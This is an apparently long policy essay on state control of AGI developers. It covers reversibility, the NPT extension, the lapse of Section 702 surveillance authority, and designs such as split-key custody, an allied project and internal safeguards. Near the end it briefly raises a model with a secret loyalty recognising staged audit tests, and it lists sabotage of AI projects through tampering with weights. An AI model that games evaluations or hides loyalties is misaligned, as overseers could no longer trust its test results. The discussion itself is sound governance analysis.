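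In this case the owners got their company back and voters lost their say over it. "Reversible" can therefore mean that former owners can recover what the state took, or that citizens can change who controls AGI and what it does, and a sale can secure the first by ending the second. The democratic argument is about citizens' control. Shareholders may deserve compensation, but nothing in Popper or Przeworski entitles them to get the company back. Where the two conflict, a democrat should put citizens first, so both supporters and opponents of permanent public custody can use this argument.

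Reversibility has limits as an argument for state control, because private suppliers also protect citizens, including an opposition that needs its own AI. Permanently removing private owners might make it harder for citizens to change course, and so might restoring them.

A practical test of any transfer of control is whether a majority hostile to the new holder, elected four years later, could change the holder's behaviour with an ordinary law that the holder would have to obey. A company with several equal rivals would probably pass, and so would a state project whose managers still depend on courts, taxpayers and staff. A company or president controlling the only model of its kind might fail.

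A company that has five equal rivals when the state sells it may have none ten years later, and voters would then have lost control of it without ever voting to give it up.

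## Reversibility as a strategic liability

A government that can reverse its policies at every election is hard for others to plan around. That may be tolerable for airline regulation, but some people would say it becomes dangerous once the government holds a decisive capability. Foreign rivals won't rely on a limit that the next president may lift. Former owners will keep staff and chips ready and lobby to get the company back. Returning it would bring a period of weak security in which nobody was sure who was in command. These worries are reasonable, but permanent state control would address them less fully than its supporters might hope.

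### Promises that the next government can break

Suppose the US government controls AGI and assures China that it won't use the models to disable Chinese nuclear forces or bring down the Chinese state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make this assurance credible to a rival. A rival that doubts the assurance might attack while it still can.

One obstacle is "type shift", a change in the state's aims over time. New people take office, and those who stay may want different things once nobody can stop them. Standard models of bargaining assume that a state's aims stay fixed, and therefore that a costly gesture today reveals how it will behave tomorrow.

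In March 2015, during the Iran nuclear talks, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran agreed to a deal anyway and got sanctions relief about six months later, before Trump pulled out in 2018. A limit that a successor can lift is worth less to a rival, but it still has some value, especially if the benefits come early.

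Even a permanent promise can be broken. In 1994, Boris Yeltsin promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. The promise had no expiry date, but Vladimir Putin annexed Crimea 20 years later. A constitutional amendment that kept AGI under US government control forever would reassure China even less than that promise reassured Ukraine, because it would determine who controlled the models without limiting how the government used them.

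The other obstacle Patell and Guest identify is that AGI could make any penalty for breaking a promise look small. They doubt that a state can prove its good intentions by spending money up front, since an aggressive state would pay too, wait for its advantage and then attack. They are more hopeful about penalties that depend on later behaviour. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside what the US government would consider today.

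A rival also has to find out in time that a limit has gone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the up-front cost. With invented values of 1 for I and 100 for D, striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102 when the chance of success is one in two, and more than 1,920 when it is one in twenty. States that can reliably retaliate can therefore safely wait to see what the other side does. The paper argues that an AGI race offers no such ability to retaliate, because whoever builds AGI first dominates everyone else.

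If that's right, a rival that waited to see whether the next president kept a promise would find out too late. Patell and Guest are much less sure that AGI would bring such dominance, because whoever held it would also have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level.

They also point out that a limit may need to last only until the strategic situation changes. If China expected to catch up within two years, a limit that Trump could be relied on to keep until he leaves office in January 2029 would be nearly as good as a permanent one. Rivals have lately caught up with leading models quickly, so permanence may be less necessary than it sounds.

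### Owners who expect the company back

A government that promises to return an AI company in eight years gives its shareholders a reason to prepare for the return. They might maintain the legal shell, stay in touch with engineers and pay for a smaller laboratory abroad.

Shareholders would also lobby for the company's return. If a returned company would be worth $500 billion (an invented figure) and a campaign raised the chance of its return by one percentage point, they could spend almost $5 billion on the campaign and still expect to profit. Something similar happened with the American railways, which Washington took over in 1917 with a promise to return them. When the official in charge, William McAdoo, asked in December 1918 for five more years, the railway companies opposed him and Congress refused.

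AI companies already have an argument that would suit such a campaign. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and officials use fear of a foreign rival to resist oversight. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The former owners of a nationalized company could say that the state project was slow, China was gaining, and only they could win. Abiri thinks such arguments overrate speed, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months.

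The same figure makes parallel capacity seem more serious, since an outside laboratory might catch up with the state quickly. But the Chinese developers that closed the gap were working as hard as they could, and a company waiting to get its property back would have far fewer chips.

Whether parallel capacity is harmful depends on what the state is trying to control. If it claims a monopoly on advanced models, a private laboratory that could build one undermines that monopoly. If it wants only to guard a few dangerous models, the same laboratory supplies independent experts who can check what officials say about those models.

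Permanent state control would give owners less reason to wait for a reversal, but it might not keep them or their staff in the country. Engineers who expected their company back in a few years might put up with government pay, but if they knew the change was permanent, they could leave at once for Abu Dhabi or London. Customers could leave too. After the June restriction on Claude Fable 5, The Cairo Review expected some foreign governments and businesses to turn to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't withdraw. A permanent state monopoly would give them more reason to switch.

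### The handover

Moving a model from one organisation to another creates opportunities for theft. Technicians have to copy the weights to new servers and give new people access, while some of the people who know the system best are looking for other jobs. Each organisation may assume the other is watching the logs.

It could be just as unclear who was in command during a hand-back. In the Fable 5 episode, authority over the model was unclear even though it stayed with one company throughout. If a model began attacking other computers halfway through a hand-back, the outgoing director, the new board and the White House might each think that somebody else had to shut it down.

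The nearest historical case is again in Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, well over a thousand strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Moscow kept the launch codes, Ukraine claimed authority over the forces there, and the last warheads didn't reach Russia until 1996. None is known to have gone missing. That is somewhat reassuring about the risks of unclear command, but less so about theft, since model weights are much easier than warheads to steal unnoticed.

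A takeover creates the same weaknesses, and they would probably be worse because it would happen in an emergency with staff who might not want to cooperate. Permanent control avoids only the later handover back to the developers, not changes of president, director or contractor, any of which can leave people unsure whose orders to follow.

A government could also hand back control without moving the models. It could sell its shares in the company and leave the models on the same guarded computers with the same security team.

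### How a permanent state project looks from abroad

The most awkward objection for supporters of permanent state control is that rivals may find it more alarming than a temporary arrangement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) criticize proposals for an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a government compound in the desert filled with requisitioned chips. They argue that satellites could easily see such a compound and that China would not wait for it to succeed, because success would let the United States dictate terms, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China would suffer as well.

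They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying and might then:

- bribe or blackmail an employee into tampering with the weights or training data
- hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant
- fire missiles at the data centre, if nothing milder had worked

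Burying the computers would offer limited protection, because insiders and hackers could still damage them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would also take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

States don't always act on such fears. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports some forms of deterrence but doubts that sabotage would stop AI progress for good. It also warns that if projects became very hard to hack, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

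Where the threat of sabotage does work, promises matter less. China wouldn't need to trust the next American president if it could sabotage American training runs. American control could then be as reversible as Congress wanted without making China less safe. Reversibility becomes a problem for rivals when they can't defend themselves and have to rely on American promises.

The Cairo Review calls the more immediate danger "mutual insecurity", in which each government treats the other's precautions as preparation for war. Some Chinese analysts cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values constrain it. American analysts often regard Chinese AI companies as effectively nationalized, although The Cairo Review found no evidence that those companies are deeply involved in China's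 weapons industry.

Permanent state ownership would remove much of the remaining doubt about whether the United States regards its AI models as weapons. A Chinese official can still tell himself that OpenAI mostly sells software to offices. That would be harder to believe if Congress officially called AI a weapon of mass destruction and took permanent ownership of the company on those grounds.

Private ownership doesn't reassure rivals much. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. If Beijing sees little difference between a company and the government, returning AGI developers to private ownership wouldn't calm it, and a permanent takeover might not alarm it much more. A fixed end date for state control could even worry a rival, because officials about to lose a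 decisive capability might be tempted to use it before then.

Even so, the form of control probably matters less than what the models can do and how much outsiders can see of them.

### A larger prize

Permanence also changes who has most to gain from capturing the government. Suppose control of a state AGI project is worth 100 a year to whoever runs the state, and people discount future benefits by 5 per cent a year. Eight years of control is then worth about 650, and permanent control is worth about 2,000.

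A president who leaves after four years gets the same benefit whether state control is reversible or permanent, so permanent control is no more tempting to anyone who means to obey the law. The extra value goes to people who expect to keep control for much longer, such as a party that plans to stop holding fair elections. It also goes to foreign intelligence services, which can spend a decade placing an agent in a permanent project and still have decades to use him.

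An expiry date might deter people who would need years of lawful manoeuvring to gain control of the project, because there might be nothing left to control by the time they succeeded.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1995, governments had to choose between a temporary and a permanent limit on a decisive capability, nuclear weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, the nuclear powers that joined promised to pursue disarmament, and all members kept the right to civilian nuclear energy.

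Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* explains why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a time limit. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but America's European allies objected. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind. Switzerland said that states without nuclear weapons couldn't commit themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arsenals. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst when conditions changed. Italy proposed a shorter, renewable treaty that would be easy to leave, which the Soviets rejected.

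The compromise was a 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. According to research that Onderco cites, about half of international security agreements have a time limit, and the average limit is five years.

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a mathematical model in which states use time limits on international agreements to learn. States that don't yet know who will gain from an agreement sign it for a limited period, watch what happens and then renegotiate. The paper's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which fits the model quite well. By 1995 the Europeans had American military protection, had lived under the treaty for a generation and no longer minded making it permanent.

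The opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They had kept their side of the bargain, but they thought the nuclear powers had done too little about disarmament. Members had three alternatives to simple permanence:

- a "green-light" extension, in which the treaty would continue for another period only if members voted for it
- a "red-light" extension, in which it would continue unless they voted to stop it
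- an extension that depended on conditions, such as progress on disarmament

South Africa described the rolling option with a positive vote in a legal analysis for the conference. Other delegations mistook it for South Africa's own position, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. The option attracted interest because it would provide both a lasting treaty and a recurring chance to pressure the nuclear powers.

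The United States did not want such a recurring vote, so it sent a delegation of 58 people led by Vice President Al Gore and lobbied hard. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, because a majority was clearly in favour. A Canadian ambassador called the goal "permanence with accountability". According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), members also agreed to hold stronger reviews every five years, finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by September 1996, negotiate another on bomb material, and work toward a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

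#### What supporters gained

A country that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know whether its neighbours will still be without them in 30 years. If the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might lapse, a cautious government has a reason to keep enough engineers and material to build a weapon quickly, and its neighbours have a reason to do the same. The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 removed the expiry date, when these suspicions would have peaked.

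The NPT's indefinite extension also made the nuclear powers less nervous about each review. According to a comment collected by the Russian think tank PIR Center, they no longer had to think about extension all the time, so members could concentrate on carrying out what they had agreed. In PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension*, a contributor credits permanence with enabling the 13 disarmament steps members adopted in 2000 and the action plan of 2010. Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, had written of a new era in global security.

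The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not provide complete certainty, because it lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

#### What the other states lost

In InDepthNews' *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference in Retrospect*, a campaigner who lobbied against making the treaty permanent recalls that his side saw the conference as a unique opportunity to press the nuclear powers to disarm. They had no equivalent opportunity after the treaty became permanent.

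They did get something in return, but it was mostly promises. The Acronym Institute judged that without the side decisions as many as a third of the members might have refused to go along, though a third couldn't have stopped a majority. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no nuclear-free Middle East.

The later reviews went badly too. In May 2026 members deadlocked over Iran, after failures over other regional disputes in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Negotiators had already dropped a call for Washington and Moscow to replace New START, their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, which expired in February (Geo News, 2026, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*). In November, members were still divided over disarmament,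 non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy (Khotcholava, 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*).

It's hard to say how much a time limit would have helped. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, compared with roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the reduction came from bargaining between Washington and Moscow. The non-nuclear states' threat to punish the United States by letting the treaty lapse was also weak, because a lapse would have left their own neighbours free to build bombs. That would probably have frightened Indonesia more than it frightened the United States.

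The complaint does show that the two halves of the bargain were unequal. Inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons aren't making them, and the NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks, lists six countries whose breaches they have found. The treaty has no such inspections for disarmament. Its members made both promises permanent even though outsiders could check only the first, and the promise to disarm is the one that has disappointed people.

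### Limits that need to last

The NPT suggests that reversibility is a liability only when other countries rely on a limit for their own safety and can check that it holds. If the United States and China agreed to cap their training runs, and each gave up some protection because the other had done so, an approaching expiry date would be dangerous. Both would buy chips and hire staff beforehand in case the cap ended, and each would see the other doing it. A limit without an expiry date, or one that renewed unless somebody objected well in advance, would avoid much of this.

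Making a limit permanent adds very little if nobody can check it, because a rival that suspects a secret data centre won't feel any safer. Patell and Guest explain that the rival would need to confirm both that the known models lack dangerous abilities and that no unknown models exist, and the tools for this are immature. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project and report whether it complied without revealing its secrets, though they call the idea speculative.

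A country can keep rules reversible without becoming less safe if no other country relies on them, as with rules on who owns a developer or how it divides its profits. For example, if the US government owned shares in Anthropic, Congress's power to sell them would add little danger for people in China.

A government could also try to achieve permanence by technical means, building models that refuse to help attack other countries or to help train any successor that would. If this worked, no later president could undo it. Patell and Guest warn that the same method could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones, and that it would make it impossible to correct a model whose goals had gone wrong.

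The NPT also limited nuclear-weapon status to the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India has refused to join partly because of this. The treaty reassures neighbours through its rule against new nuclear states, not through the special position it gives these five.

An agreement about AGI could leave out the fixed list. It might limit how models are trained or forbid certain uses for decades, while leaving each country free to decide, and to change at any time, whether a ministry or a company runs its laboratories. A Chinese inspector counting chips in a Texas data centre wouldn't need to know who would own it in ten years, as long as any new owner still had to let her in.

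## Arrangements that make some parts of control permanent and others not

Control over AGI consists of separate powers to keep the model weights, sell access to the models, run the project and inspect it. A law can make each power last for a different length of time. American nuclear law already does this, since the ban on private nuclear weapons has lasted 80 years while a reactor licence runs for at most 40. Several writers have proposed similar splits for AI.

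### Permanent custody with civilian licences

In the simplest arrangement, the state permanently keeps control of the most dangerous capabilities and licenses private firms to do the rest. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this to a uranium-enrichment plant that supplies power stations with fuel too weak for a bomb. Licensed companies or public agencies would receive a finished model, adapt it to particular jobs and sell access to it. Inspectors would watch for copying and for retraining that gave the model dangerous skills. Belfield designed this for a project shared among allies, but one country could do it alone.

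Alternatively, users could access the model through the project's own computers, so that no company held the weights. This is safer than licensing the weights to companies, because a government that withdraws a licence can't be sure it has recovered every copy. But officials could then see what journalists and the opposition asked the model. The state could hire private companies to run the computers, though officials would still control access to the building.

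Only the custody rule is permanent in this design. A licensing agency could grant and withdraw licences, and could take a capability off the reserved list once defences had caught up with it, as they might for some kinds of hacking. But officials who want more power can keep finding new dangers to add to the list, and officials under pressure from industry can define danger so narrowly that nothing qualifies. Congress could slow both by approving the list itself and leaving only the technical tests to the agency.

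The agency also needs some independence from the state's own AI business. Kalash would put any public shares in AI companies in a separate fund, with capped or suspended voting rights, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Licensing needs the same separation, because an agency that ran the state's models would have an obvious reason to delay licensing their competitors.

A plan to place only models with dangerous skills under permanent state custody fails if nobody can separate those skills from useful ones, since custody would then cover nearly every capable model.

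### A public project that only pre-trains

In the discussion that followed Hadshar and Davidson's paper, which judged centralization probably bad, one suggestion was to centralize only part of the work. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. One public project would only pre-train the models, check them for catastrophic risks and do the post-training those tasks required. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products, sell access and test each product for its intended use.

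A project that sold nothing couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. And since nobody else in the West could increase pre-training computation, Western companies couldn't race each other to bigger and riskier base models. The bans on private pre-training and on the project doing anything further would be permanent, but companies could enter and leave the market.

Congress would have to draw the line between the two, which is awkward because the project's permitted work includes making AI agents that do AI research. These agents may be the most valuable thing any AI project could own, and a director who wanted to use them for something else would already have them. The proposer suggested close monitoring as a remedy but conceded that more work was needed on whether anyone could robustly limit the project's power.

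Post-training has also become a larger source of capability since Hadshar and Davidson wrote in 2024. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Companies that all received the same base model could race in post-training instead, and one of them might produce a decisive capability from a model that the project had judged safe. If the companies held the weights, the weights could be stolen from at least six more places.

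### Control that lapses unless Congress renews it

A law with an expiry date can grant the same powers as one that lasts until repeal. But Washington usually can't agree on whether to keep a law, and without agreement the first lapses while the second stays in force.

If Congress puts AGI under state control with no end date, a president who likes the project can veto a repeal and keep control with the support of only 34 senators. If the law expires after three years, the president needs a House majority and usually 60 senators to renew it, so 41 senators can end the project by blocking the renewal.

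That makes abusive control easier to end, but it also makes it easier to end sound control by accident. On the invented numbers used earlier, the change is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of ending abusive control by more than four times as much as it raises the chance of accidentally ending sound control.

Congress has used a similar arrangement for surveillance since 2008. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and compel American phone and internet companies to help. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), the programme has nearly 350,000 targets a year. The database also includes the communications of Americans who talk to those targets, and the FBI can search it for those Americans.

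Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. For almost two decades, a bipartisan group of lawmakers has tried to require court approval for such searches, and has lost every time. They have won smaller limits, and since 2024 the law has required sign-offs, written justifications and records for the searches. Meanwhile, agencies have used the power for more purposes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), complained that agencies were using a "temporary counterterrorism authority" against drugs and for cybersecurity.

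The 2024 renewal lasted only two years, and in 2026 routine renewal broke down. Grayer (2026) reported in *FISA* that some Democrats who had supported the programme were reluctant to renew it for an administration they didn't trust. Conservative Republicans held out for the warrant rule. Extensions of five years and 18 months failed in the House, and Congress passed two stopgap extensions instead. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* records that the House did pass a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would also have banned a central bank digital currency, and the Senate declined to take it up.

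On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the surveillance authority lapsed the next day. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. So the expiry date gave Congress leverage even over an appointment unrelated to the text of the law. It also let politicians hold up a national-security programme over digital currency and, later, over Trump's elections bill, which he has demanded in return for renewal.

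But the collection continued under a year-long approval that a secret court had granted in March. That approval remains valid until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Jay Clayton, the current director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the communications collected.

The next vote may not be much of a test either. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports the programme, says the only way to renew it this year is to attach it to a larger bill. One candidate is the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen groups object because members would never vote on the warrant rule separately. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that the incoming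 Democratic majority would probably reform the law, which gives its defenders good reason to renew it quickly. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

An AGI law could avoid some of this. It could expire in the middle of a Congress, not in the weeks after an election when defeated members still vote. Congress would also have to decide in advance where the weights go the day after a lapse. The surveillance programme depends on phone and internet companies, some of which warned before the lapse that they might stop cooperating, and Clayton wants a renewal soon partly for that reason. A state that owned its models and data centres wouldn't need such cooperation, so its control would continue after the law expired unless somebody outside the project had a duty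 to lock up the weights.

### Several custodians

Another approach makes it difficult for any office to use the models alone. Cryptographers can split a key among, for example, five holders so that any three can unlock a file but any two learn nothing. If the state encrypted its weights this way, a corrupt agency with one share of the key would need help from two other holders. Belfield describes a similar arrangement for training, in which the chips would start a large run only after every party had approved it.

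The rule that nobody acts alone would be permanent, but Congress could replace the custodians as often as it liked. How much the rule protects anyone depends on whether the custodians are independent. Suppose each of the five has a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) of abusing their power. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9 per cent. If all five take orders from one president, who has the same one-in-ten chance of abusing his power, the chance is 10 per cent, and five custodians protect no better than one.

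Independent custodians are hard to arrange under American law. The Energy, Commerce and Defense departments would in effect be a single custodian, since the president can dismiss the head of each. Congress can't give the job to an official it can remove, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that such an official may not hold executive power. State governors are more independent, but few could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

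Separate public laboratories, each with its own model, could inspect one another's work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear warheads, have reviewed each other's designs for decades. These reviews help catch engineering mistakes but offer little protection against a bad order from above, because both laboratories answer to the Energy Department. Having several laboratories also means there are several sets of weights to steal. Encrypting a single set and splitting the key among several holders avoids that problem, but it mainly protects a model that nobody is using. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever runs it may be able to copy them unless the chips are built to prevent it.

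Custodians can also deadlock. If three of five have to agree, three refusals can hold up an urgent defence against a cyberattack.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes spreading the checks more widely, among the people, the state, companies and the most influential AI systems. It counts those systems as a fourth kind of actor because of the power they exercise, without claiming that they are persons. The scheme relies on institutions that can already distribute power, so it is better suited to a country whose checks still work than to one trying to restore them.

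### An allied project

Allied governments are the custodians least likely to take orders from an American president. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that AGI would probably serve mainly commercial purposes, which made Intelsat, the satellite consortium, a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The paper describes the draft as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, but it is specific enough to show how the arrangement might fail.

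The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, a limit 1,000 times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for their exclusive consortium. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Half of its computing power would be in the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. At least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

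The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including releasing weights, deploying a model, and passing the right to commercialise the technology to private companies, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The arrangement would therefore allow a hand-back to private companies without guaranteeing one, and the United States or any four founders could block it.

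However, the treaty text in the appendix leaves out the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy non-voting shares from a block worth 23 per cent of the total. If they bought the whole block and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could take every major decision by itself.

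The treaty would be interim, and members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, much as Intelsat's members replaced their first agreement. But by then the United States would have half the chips, most of the votes and possibly AGI, giving it a stronger bargaining position than it had with Intelsat. The kill switches and encryption are meant to stop it from taking over, but they would also let a spy or blackmailer target any of nine governments. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable.

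Belfield would start smaller and give the allies less. His partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies has five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The partnership trains one frontier model, with thorough testing and security.
3. If that works, members decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger one.
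4. The remaining private and national projects join.
5. The partnership becomes a place for monitoring and verification agreements with adversaries such as China.

The fourth phase wouldn't ban private training. The newest chips would go to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, which would sell its old chips to licensed companies when it upgraded. The partnership would therefore keep its lead permanently, even though it gave up each generation of chips. Members could stop fairly easily during the first three phases, but after the fourth there might be no independent frontier developer left to return to.

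Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions, and the allies to be able to object or leave. A threat to leave would be serious from the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, but less serious from most of the others. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgments, and the ranking on misuse seems generous because the allies would have no votes.

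### The five designs compared

| Design | Does it stop dangerous spread? | Can voters remove those in charge? | Can rivals rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent custody, civilian licences | Yes, if dangerous skills can be kept out of licensed models | Yes, through ordinary elections, while officials still obey the result | Partly: custody lasts, but any limit on use can change |
| Public pre-training, private products | Less well, since many companies adapt the models | Yes for the project, no for the companies | Not much: the project keeps its research agents |
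| Control that lapses unless renewed | Only while it is in force, unless someone locks up the weights | Yes, and Congress can end the project without a new law | Least of the five |
| Several custodians | Yes with a split key, less well with separate models | Only if some custodians don't answer to the president | Somewhat: a secret attack needs more accomplices |
| Allied project | Among members, if security holds in every country | Only their own government, which may be outvoted | More than on one country, especially if allies can veto deployment |

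The "yes" answers about elections all depend on the government still needing people who could refuse an illegal order. None of the designs does well on all three questions, but a country could combine them. For example, it could permanently ban private possession of a few capabilities, make the authority of the agency that guards them expire every few years, and give an ally part of the key.

### Safeguards inside the project

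Voters, custodians and allies all depend on accurate information from inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development and asks what would make this less dangerous. She takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals include:

- a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems
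- internal auditors, and a team that estimates risks but doesn't manage them
- emergency pauses that either the technical staff or the leadership can start
- a channel in which a representative speaks for an anonymous dissenter and someone has to resolve the complaint
- a prepared response to an attempt by insiders to seize power

Technical teams would report on what the models can do at regular intervals, whenever the computation behind them grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Urgent warnings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse bases this route on CRITIC, a channel for intelligence alerts that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

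Those reports would go to the board, senior officials and the internal audit and risk teams. Voters would need a published version, and Section 702 is a discouraging precedent. In its March ruling, the court found fault with the FBI's search filters, and a fact sheet dated eight days later put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 per cent. The law required officials to declassify the ruling or publish a summary by 13 September, but in late October two senators complained that it was still secret. The Justice Department's inspector general had also found that the FBI's own audit office was understaffed and was being merged into another division.

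The officials seem to have faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Congress could make an AGI project's authority to start new training runs lapse whenever a required report is not published on time. It could also pay for outside auditors itself and give them direct access to the models, since a director who dislikes an internal audit office can leave it understaffed.

Some safeguards could go into the models themselves. Forethought's proposal would prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any single country or person. It would also make the rules on a model's values a major decision, so changing them would require the agreement of at least six governments under the stricter voting rule. This partly answers the worry that whoever controls training can remove every refusal at once. A national project could give its board a veto over such changes.

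Deciding which orders a model should refuse is harder. An order to fire on peaceful protesters is clearly enough unlawful, but officials who break the law usually have a lawyer who argues that their actions are legal. In the surveillance case, the court reportedly found that narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search of that person, and the Justice Department was reportedly appealing. A model trained to refuse unlawful searches would have had to decide whether this search was lawful before the courts had settled the question.

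A short list of specific orders for the model to refuse would be more dependable. It might include orders to hide a training run from the board, remove another model's refusals, or help anyone stay in office after losing an election. Auditors could check that the model refuses by giving it staged orders, though a model with a secret loyalty might recognise the test.
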